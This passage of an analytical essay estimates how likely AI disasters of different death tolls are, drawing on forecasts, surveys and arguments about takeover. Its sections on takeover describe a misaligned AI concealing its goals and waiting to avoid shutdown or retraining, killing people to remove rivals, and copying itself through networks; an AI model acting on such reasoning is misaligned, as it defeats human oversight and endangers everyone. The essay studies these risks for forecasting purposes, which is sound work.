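The first three rows are power laws because every barrier in a row has the same chance of failing. Stronger barriers make the line steeper. Clauset's exponent for interstate wars corresponds to barriers that each fail about 30% of the time, so equally strong barriers that fail less often give a steeper line than the one for wars. A curve gets steeper as the toll rises only if the later barriers are stronger than the earlier ones, as in the last row. It is reasonable to expect this within a single disaster,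 because people notice a large disaster sooner than a small one, more governments join the response, and the remaining victims are harder to reach. But a large disaster can also overwhelm hospitals or break supply chains, which would make the later barriers weaker.

An obstacle makes the curve steeper only if it has to be overcome to get from a smaller toll to a larger one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and Hadshar gives his probabilities for the first four. Carlsmith put the probability at 65% that people can build sufficiently capable AI systems, 80% that they have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and 65% that some of the systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. The product of these is 14%. His estimate for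 an existential catastrophe was 5%, so he considered a trillion-dollar disaster less than three times as likely as the worst outcome. The first three steps made every such disaster less likely, whatever its size, so someone who is sceptical about all three can still expect a shallow curve.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the chances that each barrier fails gives the wrong answer if someone estimates each chance separately and ignores the earlier failures. A disaster that has already passed six barriers is probably unusual, so the seventh may not stop it either.

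In another invented example, 95% of AI disasters with at least 100 deaths face the strengthening barriers in the last row of the table, and the other 5% have a cause that gets past each barrier 90% of the time. The chance of at least 10,000 deaths barely changes, from 33% to 34%, but the chance of at least a billion rises almost fiftyfold, from 0.04% to 1.9%. A disaster that has killed 100 million people has an 85% chance of belonging to the 5%, so the chance that the last barrier fails is 78% instead of 10%. If only 1% of disasters were of this kind, the chance of at least a billion deaths would still be about 0.4%.

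Barriers that share a weakness can fail together. If hospitals, power companies and armies all used the same AI model, one flaw could disable them all at once. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that many AI systems may fail at the same time, rather than just one. Other systems then could not be relied on to contain the damage.

A single capable adversary can look for a way around every barrier, so a barrier that stops 99% of accidents may stop far fewer deliberate attacks. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) argues that a small but cognitively superior AI would only have to capture a few critical levers of power. Its example is Portugal, a small kingdom that in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used modestly better ships and cannon to control sea routes and force concessions from much larger states. But the Portuguese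 wanted trade, and controlling a population is different from killing a large part of it.

Some of the worried forecasters in the XPT argued that one careless developer or one successful attempt would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a single attempt has a 0.04% chance of killing a billion people, 100 independent attempts have about a 4% chance that at least one will do so. But more attempts raise the expected number of disasters by the same factor at every size, so the largest disasters don't become a bigger share of the total.

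The assumption that the barriers are independent is therefore the weakest part of the case for a steep curve. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer many separate defences to one chokepoint, which is a sensible response to shared weaknesses but helps less against an adversary that can defeat each type of defence. One of their main disagreements with their critics is whether such an adversary could exist.

### Uncertainty about each step

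Most people are unsure how strong any given barrier is. Bates, a health economist, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that this uncertainty makes a low risk more likely than people realise. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's six steps, assuming that human-level AI had been invented. Multiplying the group's averages gave an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

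Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had developed to estimate the chance that alien civilisations exist. A computer drew one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result is the level of risk in one possible world. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in around 5%. The geometric mean of the odds gave a probability of 1.6%.

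The results cluster at the low end because the six answers are multiplied together, so high answers can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. One strong barrier is therefore enough to make a world fairly safe, even if the other five are weak.

The method has the same problem as the barrier argument, and Bates admits that it fails if the answers to different steps are correlated. In the discussion of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates reported that ten of the 42 respondents had given at least one probability below 10%, and some had given several. Drawing the answer to each step separately spreads out the low answers, so nearly 40% of the simulated worlds contain at least one, compared with 24% of the respondents. Keeping each person's answers together raises the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Removing the most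 extreme answers raises it more, to about 7%.

Another objection was that there may be several routes to a catastrophe. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a total chance of almost 10%. Bates replied that anyone who believes this should publish a model with several routes, and that each route would probably still contain some steps whose probabilities must be multiplied.

The most important reply concerns the choice of average. If the simulated worlds are equally likely, the overall probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary mean of their probabilities, which was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. The safer half of the worlds contributes at most about 1.5 percentage points of this, so at least five sixths of the risk comes from the other half. Expected deaths also depend on the ordinary mean. If every catastrophe killed a billion people, the expected toll would be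 about 97 million, compared with 16 million using the headline figure, although Bates's question was about permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. Bates agreed that the geometric mean might not be the best summary, but maintained that any single number hides the difference between safe and dangerous worlds.

Bates's result also bears more on how likely AI disasters are overall than on how quickly the likelihood falls as they get larger. The respondents gave a 57% chance that an AI powerful enough to do a lot of damage would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, and an 87% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Together these give such an AI about even odds of causing an existential catastrophe, which is far from a steep decline in likelihood. But answers varied most on whether people could contain such an AI, and the self-described experts put the chance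 of failure at 76%. Bates considers containment the most useful question to investigate, and thinks the overall risk is very probably low if people could contain a misbehaving AI at least 60% of the time.

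## The view that AI will kill either few people or nearly everyone

Barriers make large death tolls unlikely only if they can stop whatever is killing people. Some researchers think that no barrier would stop an AI far more capable than humans, and that the AI's own actions would do little harm before it reached that level. They therefore expect a two-humped distribution, with little probability between small disasters and the death of nearly everyone.

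A commenter on Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The market therefore covers only the less likely case in which half a billion people die and Manifold can still pay its traders. If that is right, the market price leaves out most of the risk.

The commenter was probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of halting frontier AI development, since someone who replied addressed him by name. That person asked which part of his model implies that an AI would go suddenly from killing no one to killing everyone.

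### Before an AI can win

In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that harm does not grow in proportion to capability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. They say that below some level of capability, an AI cannot overpower humanity whatever its goals are.

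An AI below that level may still have goals that its developers would reject. But attacking early would probably get it shut down or retrained, while waiting would improve its chances. So an AI that will eventually kill everyone has a reason not to kill anyone until it is confident of winning.

This step assumes that the AI is patient and judges its own strength correctly. People often start wars too early, and an AI could make the same mistake. It could also have a good reason to strike early, for example if it expected a more capable rival AI to appear soon. A failed attack might kill thousands or millions of people, which would put it in the gap between the two humps.

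The argument that an AI would wait until it could win also makes the view hard to test. If an AI causes few deaths over a long period, it may have no harmful goals, may be waiting, or may develop such goals only once it is more capable. Its record should still count as some evidence of safety if it could plausibly have won and did nothing, but testing an AI that capable is dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument only to superintelligence. They accept that a terrorist might use a much weaker AI to make a biological weapon that "decimates the population", and the commenter on Manifold also calls an engineered pandemic the most likely way for AI to kill 5% of humanity without killing everyone. Somebody who thinks such pandemics are likely could therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence and still expect a severity curve with no gap between few deaths and nearly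 everyone dying.

### After an AI has won

The other half of the answer is why an AI that can defeat humanity would not stop partway. In Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI is completely indifferent to people and needs energy, which the biosphere contains a lot of. The sun contains far more, but the AI can use both, so it will use the biosphere as long as this yields more energy than it takes. If the AI also builds structures around the sun to capture its light, the Earth freezes.

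Soares adds that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill people deliberately, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching the survivors indefinitely while they tried to evade surveillance.

The XPT forecasters argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down remote villagers. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that people in remote places could die even if the AI didn't hunt them. It accepts that many people would survive a nuclear war. But a nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius and antibodies can slow a pandemic, whereas an industrial economy run by an AI could keep doubling until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. Waste heat from its factories and data centres could make the whole surface of the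 Earth uninhabitable, including the Sahara.

On this view, the later barriers in the barrier model hardly matter. Once an AI has defeated the armies and governments that might have stopped it at ten million deaths, nothing is left to stop it at one billion, so the severity curve is flat across the largest tolls.

AISafety.info lists the conditions that the conclusion depends on. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, fail to give it human values and fail to control it. The AI then has to try to take over, succeed completely and care about nothing that would lead it to spare people. Most of these conditions affect how likely AI is to kill nearly everyone, but only the last two affect whether the deaths would stop partway.

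### Why few disasters would kill half of humanity

Levin makes the most detailed case that AI will kill either few people or nearly everyone in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts. He expects people to fight back once they see that the AI's activities will kill them. Either they defeat it before it has a decisive advantage, or it exterminates them to remove the threat. He sees few stable situations in which billions are dead and the AI tolerates the survivors.

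He also argues that defences tend to limit the damage until they fail, and that deaths then rise abruptly. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep most patients alive, but the death toll can grow more than tenfold once the hospitals are full and the factories close. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the enemy defeats it.

Levin's third argument compares humanity to the passengers of an airliner. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a share such as 35% or 50%. Very few combinations of impact speed and angle kill about half the passengers. Levin thinks equally few combinations of an AI's capabilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

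The comparison is weaker than it looks because passengers all experience the same crash at the same moment, while people on Earth live under very different conditions. Most recorded wars and epidemics killed only part of the population they reached. The analogy works best for an AI that has already defeated humanity and can treat everyone as one group.

Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would be perfectly rational. When current models defy people, he writes, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona, so a future AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself. But an irrational AI is also more likely to attack before it can win, which would make death tolls between the two extremes more likely.

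Levin puts a 63% chance on superintelligence killing less than 1% of humanity, 8% on it killing between 1% and 99%, and 29% on extinction or a few survivors in zoo-like conditions. He gives no deadline. The probability of at least a given number of deaths would fall only from 37% at about 80 million deaths to 29% at nearly eight billion. The exponent over this range is about 0.05, which matches the flattest step in Manifold's prices.

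He also calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. His other numbers give this result if the 37% consists entirely of takeovers, the 63% includes none, and the cases in between kill half of humanity on average. The figure therefore seems to exclude takeovers that kill few people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers in which nobody died, the average would fall to 70%.

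### Mathematical versions of a sudden jump

The two-humped view has a parallel in other fields. Sornette and Ouillon use the term "dragon-kings" for extreme events that some amplifying process makes more common than a power law predicts. For AI, the amplifying process would be a takeover, because people can normally end a malfunction by switching the system off, but an AI that has taken over can prevent this. A power law could therefore fit ordinary malfunctions perfectly and still greatly underestimate the chance of the largest disaster.

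This view requires two separate mechanisms, and large events alone do not prove that there are two. Clauset and Woodard fitted curves to data on terrorism without the 9/11 attack in New York, and the curves still gave an attack of that size a substantial probability. The attack therefore need not have been a "dragon-king", an outlier produced by a different mechanism from smaller events, though nobody could run the same check after human extinction.

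Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive extreme losses from a sudden change in an AI system. In the model, a single number α varies at random and might measure the system's computing power, its autonomy or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. When α is below a critical value c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above c, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one.

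If the smallest loss after a jump is J, it follows that for every loss y between zero and J

P(Y > y) = P(α > c)

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so the severity curve is flat up to J. This is the flat stretch of a two-humped distribution, and deriving it requires no assumption about the AI's motives.

The shape beyond J depends on how the loss grows as α moves further past the critical value. Perrier lets the harmful state grow with that distance to the power m, and the loss grow with the state to the power p. With a constant K, this gives

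P(Y > y) ≈ P(α > c + K × y^(1/(mp)))

Perrier concludes that the losses can have a heavy tail, but in this formula the heavy tail has to come from α. In the paper's main example, m is one half. If the loss is proportional to the state, so that p is 1, a loss ten times as large requires α to go a hundred times as far past the critical value. If the chance of α going a given distance past that value falls exponentially with the distance, the losses would have a tail even thinner than an exponential one.

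The example also lacks a jump. Its equation for the system's potential is V = x³ − αx, which has a stable state at x = √(α/3) when α is above its critical value of zero. That state starts at zero and grows smoothly, so a system just past the critical value does almost no damage. Perrier's proof assumes that the harmful state grows without limit as α approaches the critical value from above. Losses would then be largest just past the critical value and shrink as α increases, which would be strange for AI risk.

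The paper contains no measurements of AI systems, and Perrier calls the meaning of α an open question. The model shows how a gap in the curve could arise, but gives no reason to think AI has such a critical value.

### How many people a takeover would kill

People who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously still disagree about whether it would kill nearly everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that outcome overwhelmingly more likely than survival. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (If Anyone Builds It) compares the title of their book to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison; the warning is correct even though a miracle cure is possible.

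Ryan Greenblatt gives much lower numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that a takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, would kill about 50% of people in expectation and has about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He agrees with Soares that such AIs would kill everyone if they had no motive to keep people alive.

He disagrees mainly about how strong that motive would have to be. Sparing humanity would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough. Training might leave an AI with such a preference, or the AI might expect something in return from other powerful beings, such as aliens it meets later.

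Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that it would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or because rival AIs are in an industrial race that none can afford to slow. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and prevents mass death from industrial expansion. He estimates the deaths from each cause separately:

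| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that a large share of humanity dies | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The AI wants to kill people | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | not given | 5% | 25% |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Some of these deaths would not count in an ordinary forecasting question, because Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for extinction and counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, rewires their brains so thoroughly that they become someone else.

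The 85% is the most disputed number. One reader of his notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, because developers who could reliably give an AI such a preference would probably have prevented the takeover too. Using 15% instead lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%. Soares similarly thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Even a billionth of the reachable universe may be an entire galaxy, so a slight preference would protect people only if the AI gained little from having one more galaxy.

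Christiano argues in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* that billions would die in about 50% of takeovers, not 99%. He says humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, or $100 a year by his estimate, on preserving the environment or on not killing people it mostly doesn't care about. He considers it possible that an indifferent AI would kill people for resources, but thinks other causes are more likely. AIs might fight each other in a war where a lead of a few days decides the winner. A weaker AI might have to kill many people, or carry out threats, to take over. Or an AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

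Soares replied that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He also said that his post covers only an AI that is completely indifferent. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to build an altered version of them. He counts that as killing the originals, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as death.

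The weaker AI that Christiano describes affects the shape of the curve, because a hard-fought takeover could stop at almost any death toll. Greenblatt's revised estimates in the same discussion were a 40% chance that a takeover kills more than half of humanity and a 20% chance that it kills more than 99%. By these estimates, half of the takeovers that kill most people would leave more than 80 million survivors. Levin's argument implies that such an outcome should be rare.

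On a severity curve, however, this difference is hard to see, because the distance from half of humanity to all of it is less than a third of the distance covered by a tenfold increase. A forecaster who expects four billion deaths would draw nearly the same graph as one who expects eight billion, with a hump at the far right.

The disagreement also has a limited effect on the chance of a billion deaths. Greenblatt's figures imply that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill an average of about 35% of people in the other 75% of cases. For the average to be that high, at least a quarter of those other cases must kill more than a billion people. The chance that a takeover kills a billion people is therefore at least about 44%, and moving from Greenblatt's view to near-certain extinction would only about double it. The probability of a takeover matters much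 more, since the two groups in the adversarial collaboration gave probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2100 that differed by a factor of more than 150. Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements about deaths after a takeover should not change what most people do.

### Takeover and mass death as separate forecasts

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a further 9% chance that most people would die in that period for other reasons, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He warned that his answer to such questions might be 33% one day and 66% another.

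He therefore gives a takeover a 50% chance of leaving most people alive, and nearly half of his probability of mass death comes from scenarios without a takeover. The all-or-nothing argument does not cover those scenarios. In a war, for example, neither side has to want everyone dead, and the fighting can end at any point.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future. Disempowered people might be healthy and prosperous, so an argument for extinction also has to explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive. Evidence that AIs could seize power is therefore not enough to establish the upper hump, where nearly everyone dies. A takeover that killed nobody belongs at the far left of a curve of death tolls, even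 though many people would consider it one of the worst possible outcomes.

Public warnings often don't distinguish between these outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the probability of doom at 10% to 20% and Elon Musk at around 20%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. These estimates don't specify a death toll, so they can't be placed precisely on the curve. Hinton called such estimates wild guesses that express a gut feeling.

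Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). He considered the risk from existing models low but was worried about future systems that improve themselves. His figure is for extinction, whereas Christiano's 22% is for a takeover, whatever its death toll.

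Comparing the two forecasts requires an assumption about how deadly a takeover would be. If takeovers were the only route to extinction and had a 25% chance of causing it, as Greenblatt estimates, Hubinger's figure would require more than a 40% chance of a takeover within ten years. If nearly every takeover killed everyone, slightly more than 10% would be enough.

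## Which causes of death could reach a billion

If AI disasters follow a single power law, the kinds of failure that kill hundreds of people should occasionally kill a billion. People who expect a distribution with two humps think the largest disasters would have a different cause from smaller ones, while sceptics think something would stop almost every cause long before it killed a billion people. Each view fits some causes but not others.

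Forecasters in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, most often expected the first event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. There is little reason to expect the same order for a disaster that kills a billion people.

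### Failures that stay where they start

Transport accidents have the clearest limit on deaths. The deadliest aviation accident, the collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. An AI fault shared by many aircraft could kill far more, but airliners carry only a million or two people at any one moment. Even if a fault brought them all down at once, the death toll would be several hundred times smaller than a billion.

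The death toll from an infrastructure failure depends on how many people rely on the system and how long repairs take. The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada cut power to about 50 million people, and around 100 died. Estimates of deaths from the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam and others in China range from 26,000 to 240,000, and the higher ones include people who died of hunger and disease afterwards. Infrastructure failures can therefore kill on a large scale if they release something destructive or cut off food and clean water for long enough.

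A billion deaths would probably require an outage that covered several continents for months and left no working region able to send help. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how essential institutions everywhere could fail together if they depend on the same AI models or infrastructure, which could leave no region able to help. But they also stress that local failure, spread and failed intervention are separate steps, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

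Cyberattacks are harder to classify because malicious code can copy itself, but each death still requires a machine that somebody's life depends on. Most forecasts of the damage are financial. Allianz Commercial (2026) cites estimates that the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update disabled millions of computers in 2024, may have cost billions of dollars. It also cites a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's in which a major global cyberattack costs $3.5 trillion over five years. That is 35 times LEAP's damage threshold, which such an attack would meet even if nobody died.

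### Disasters that grow by themselves

An outbreak of an infectious disease keeps killing people unless something stops it, whereas each plane crash requires a separate failure. It would take about 1.7 million crashes the size of the Tenerife crash to kill a billion people. The death toll of an outbreak that has killed 100 people would reach a billion after doubling a little over 23 times. If the toll doubled every week, that would take less than six months, and each week's delay in the response would double the deaths.

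Every outbreak eventually stops doubling, because it runs out of people to infect and the survivors change their behaviour and develop treatments. The number of people who die before then depends on the disease and the response, and may be anywhere from a few to a large part of humanity.

Wars also grow, but through people's decisions, as each side responds to the other's attacks. The fighting can escalate until one side gives up or runs out of weapons and soldiers. The Second World War killed 70 to 85 million people in six years, around 3% of humanity. The same share today would be about 250 million. Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions much faster, and a billion deaths would become plausible if smoke from burning cities caused harvests to fail worldwide.

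Military systems are the best example of a single cause that could produce both small and very large death tolls. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target might kill a few hundred people, but the same mistake during a crisis between nuclear powers might start a war. The maximum death toll would depend on the two countries' arsenals and how their governments react, so better evidence about AI would not help much in estimating it.

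### Epidemics and AI

A laboratory-related disaster can kill far more people if the disease spreads from person to person. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the deaths were limited to those exposed to the leak. The influenza of 1977, which many researchers trace to a laboratory or a vaccine trial, spread around the world and killed an estimated 700,000.

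If the influenza pandemic of 1918, the worst on record, happened again today, it would kill far fewer than a billion people. It killed around 50 million out of 1.8 billion, and the same share of today's population would be about 230 million. A disease that infected 60% of humanity would have to kill about a fifth of those it infected to reach a billion deaths. COVID-19 killed less than 1% of those it infected.

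For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists in a test on troubleshooting experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

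The median expert in the institute's survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were added, which would remove nearly nine tenths of the increase. The first safeguard is for AI companies to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against misuse. The second is a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The first is hard to achieve while openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

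In a later trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic tasks in a real laboratory (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Of those who could use both the internet and language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference could be due to chance. The median forecast from 77 superforecasters and experts had been 27% with language models and 12% without.

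The same forecasters estimated the risk that people will, deliberately or by accident, cause an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The middle half of the first-round estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

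These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the earlier 1.5%. When the second group answered, AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold, yet that group's median matched the first group's baseline. The two groups consisted of different people, so they may have disagreed, or a test score may seem more alarming as a hypothetical than as a fact. The trial is now weak reassurance, because it used models from the summer of 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since.

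All these numbers concern 100,000 deaths, and a billion is 10,000 times as many. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scenario in which AI raises the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths per year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than a billion.

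With that average, at most 1 in 700 such epidemics could kill a billion people, and only if the other 699 killed nobody. The chance of a billion deaths from this source is at most about 1 in 70,000 per year, or 0.02% by 2040, while Manifold's traders gave 7% for AI disasters of all kinds. So epidemics from lone attackers could be one of the likelier ways for AI to kill a million people and still add almost nothing to the chance of a billion deaths. The report expects higher damages, though, if AI also helps people discover new viruses.

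Forecasters who considered every kind of attacker gave higher numbers. According to Williams, superforecasters in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and biorisk experts gave 3%. Spread evenly over the period, these chances are about 0.01% and 0.04% per year. Compared with the 0.3% baseline for 100,000 deaths, they imply tail exponents of roughly 0.4 and 0.2. The surveys had different participants and definitions, but the comparison suggests that forecasters expect a heavy tail for epidemics even before they consider AI.

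### What the Delphi categories contain

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for different types of risk. The table shows the risks with the highest published averages, with 95% confidence intervals for the average where available. The figures for environmental harm (17%), governance failure (14%) and false information (7%) come from the trade news site PPC Land.

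| Type of risk | With no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (17–26%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% (15–28%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% (12–25%) | 11% |
| AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones | 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12–22%) | 7% |
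| Governance failure | 14% | not given |
| False information | 13% (9–18%) | 7% |

Few of these are direct causes of death, as an epidemic is. Competition and governance failure kill people only by making some other disaster more likely. The category of weapons and cyberattacks combines computer malware with autonomous and biological weapons, which differ greatly in how many people they could kill, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% belongs to disasters that spread by themselves.

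The study's definition of a catastrophe is also a problem, because it includes many kinds of harm besides a million deaths. One example on the scale is several countries losing power. Read literally, that would include the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which ended within a day in most places and was linked by news reports to fewer than a dozen deaths. One panellist wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceeded the catastrophic level. The panellist put that level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the study's $100 billion over five years. The ranking is useful for deciding which risks need attention, but it is of very little use for judging which of them could kill a billion people.

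### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control over AI could in principle cause any number of deaths. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide it into degrees by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt once it has begun).

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The economic damage stays below the level at which the US government treats an event as national in scale.
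- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

An AI agent that deletes a company's records before the staff shut it down would be a deviation. Both an agent that keeps copying itself through hospital networks for weeks and a disaster that killed a billion people before the survivors regained control would be bounded losses of control. Most of the severity curve therefore lies within this middle category.

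Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from earlier writings on a graph of the two measures, but they used economic impact as a stand-in for both, so the graph can't be converted into death tolls. They also gave no probabilities.

Persistence is the more useful of the two measures for judging whether a small disaster could become a large one. Both the AI and the harm it causes can persist. If an AI system helped release a contagious pathogen, the epidemic would continue even if operators switched the system off the same day. By contrast, deaths caused by a faulty system controlling a power grid would largely stop once engineers disconnected it and restored the power.

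Stix and colleagues also argue that the consequences of losing control of an AI system depend heavily on where people deploy it, what tools and resources it can access, and what it has permission to do. Small and large losses of control could therefore have the same trigger, such as a conflict between the AI's goals and its operators' goals, or an ordinary malfunction. A fault that would be a nuisance in an office assistant could be a catastrophe in a system with wide access to weapons or infrastructure.

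This supports the idea of one continuous curve, but only for disasters in which people can still intervene. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a hostile superintelligence would not stop partway, then once people can no longer intervene, only the size of the human population limits the number of deaths.

### Adding the causes together

A severity curve for AI is the sum of the curves for all these causes. It can look like a smooth power law even if none of those curves does. In the following invented example, there is a 40% chance of one AI disaster with at least 100 deaths and no chance of a second, so the probabilities in each column can be added.

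| Cause | 100 deaths or more | 10,000 or more | 1 million or more | 100 million or more | 1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local failure | 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regional outage or cyberattack | 9% | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| War | 4% | 4% | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Epidemic | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0 |
| Loss of control | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Total | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3.5% |

The total in the bottom row halves with every hundredfold rise in deaths, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.15, the same as the average for Manifold's prices. Four of the five causes have a limit below a billion deaths, and the fifth kills at least a billion people in seven cases out of eight, so the steady fall in the total does not come from a single process by which all AI disasters grow and sometimes fail to stop.

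The total probability falls slowly as the death toll rises because different causes reach their limits at different tolls. As with a group's average forecast, the total curve can be flat only where the curve for at least one fairly likely cause is still flat. Causes with low limits, however common, cannot add up to a high probability of a billion deaths. Anyone who accepts Manifold's 7% must therefore believe that at least one cause could plausibly kill a billion people. The main candidates are loss of control of AI, a nuclear war followed by famine, and an engineered epidemic far worse than that of 1918.

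In the example, preventing every local failure would cut the chance of a disaster from 40% to 22% but would not change the chance of one that kills 10,000 or more people. Preventing loss of control would cut the chance of a disaster only to 36%, but the chance of 100 million deaths would fall from 5% to 1% and the chance of a billion to zero. If every disaster kills the minimum number for its column, loss of control accounts for a tenth of the disasters and 97% of the expected deaths.

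The example assumes that each disaster has a single cause. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers how several harms from AI, such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power, could worsen each other until together they amount to a catastrophe. Something similar happened in 1918, when troop movements helped spread an influenza that killed far more people than the fighting did.

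Such combinations can kill more people than the first cause could alone. Suppose one in three of the example's wars with at least a million deaths also started an epidemic that killed 100 million. The chance of at least 100 million deaths would then rise from 5% to 6%, and a forecaster who estimated wars and epidemics separately would miss the extra percentage point.

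## Whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protection

A warning event is a smaller disaster or near miss that makes people take precautions against a larger one. If AI disasters grow in size over the years and people learn from each, their precautions may prevent the largest ones. People would have little chance to do this if the first large disaster killed nearly everyone.

### How much a warning can change

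Manifold's prices correspond to about 1.5 expected disasters with at least 100 deaths before 2040, including about 0.07 with at least a billion deaths. If these disasters arrive independently and at a steady rate, a smaller disaster would precede only about 47% of the billion-death ones. Even if the first disaster with at least 100 deaths led to perfect protection against anything worse, the chance of a billion deaths would fall only from 7% to about 4%.

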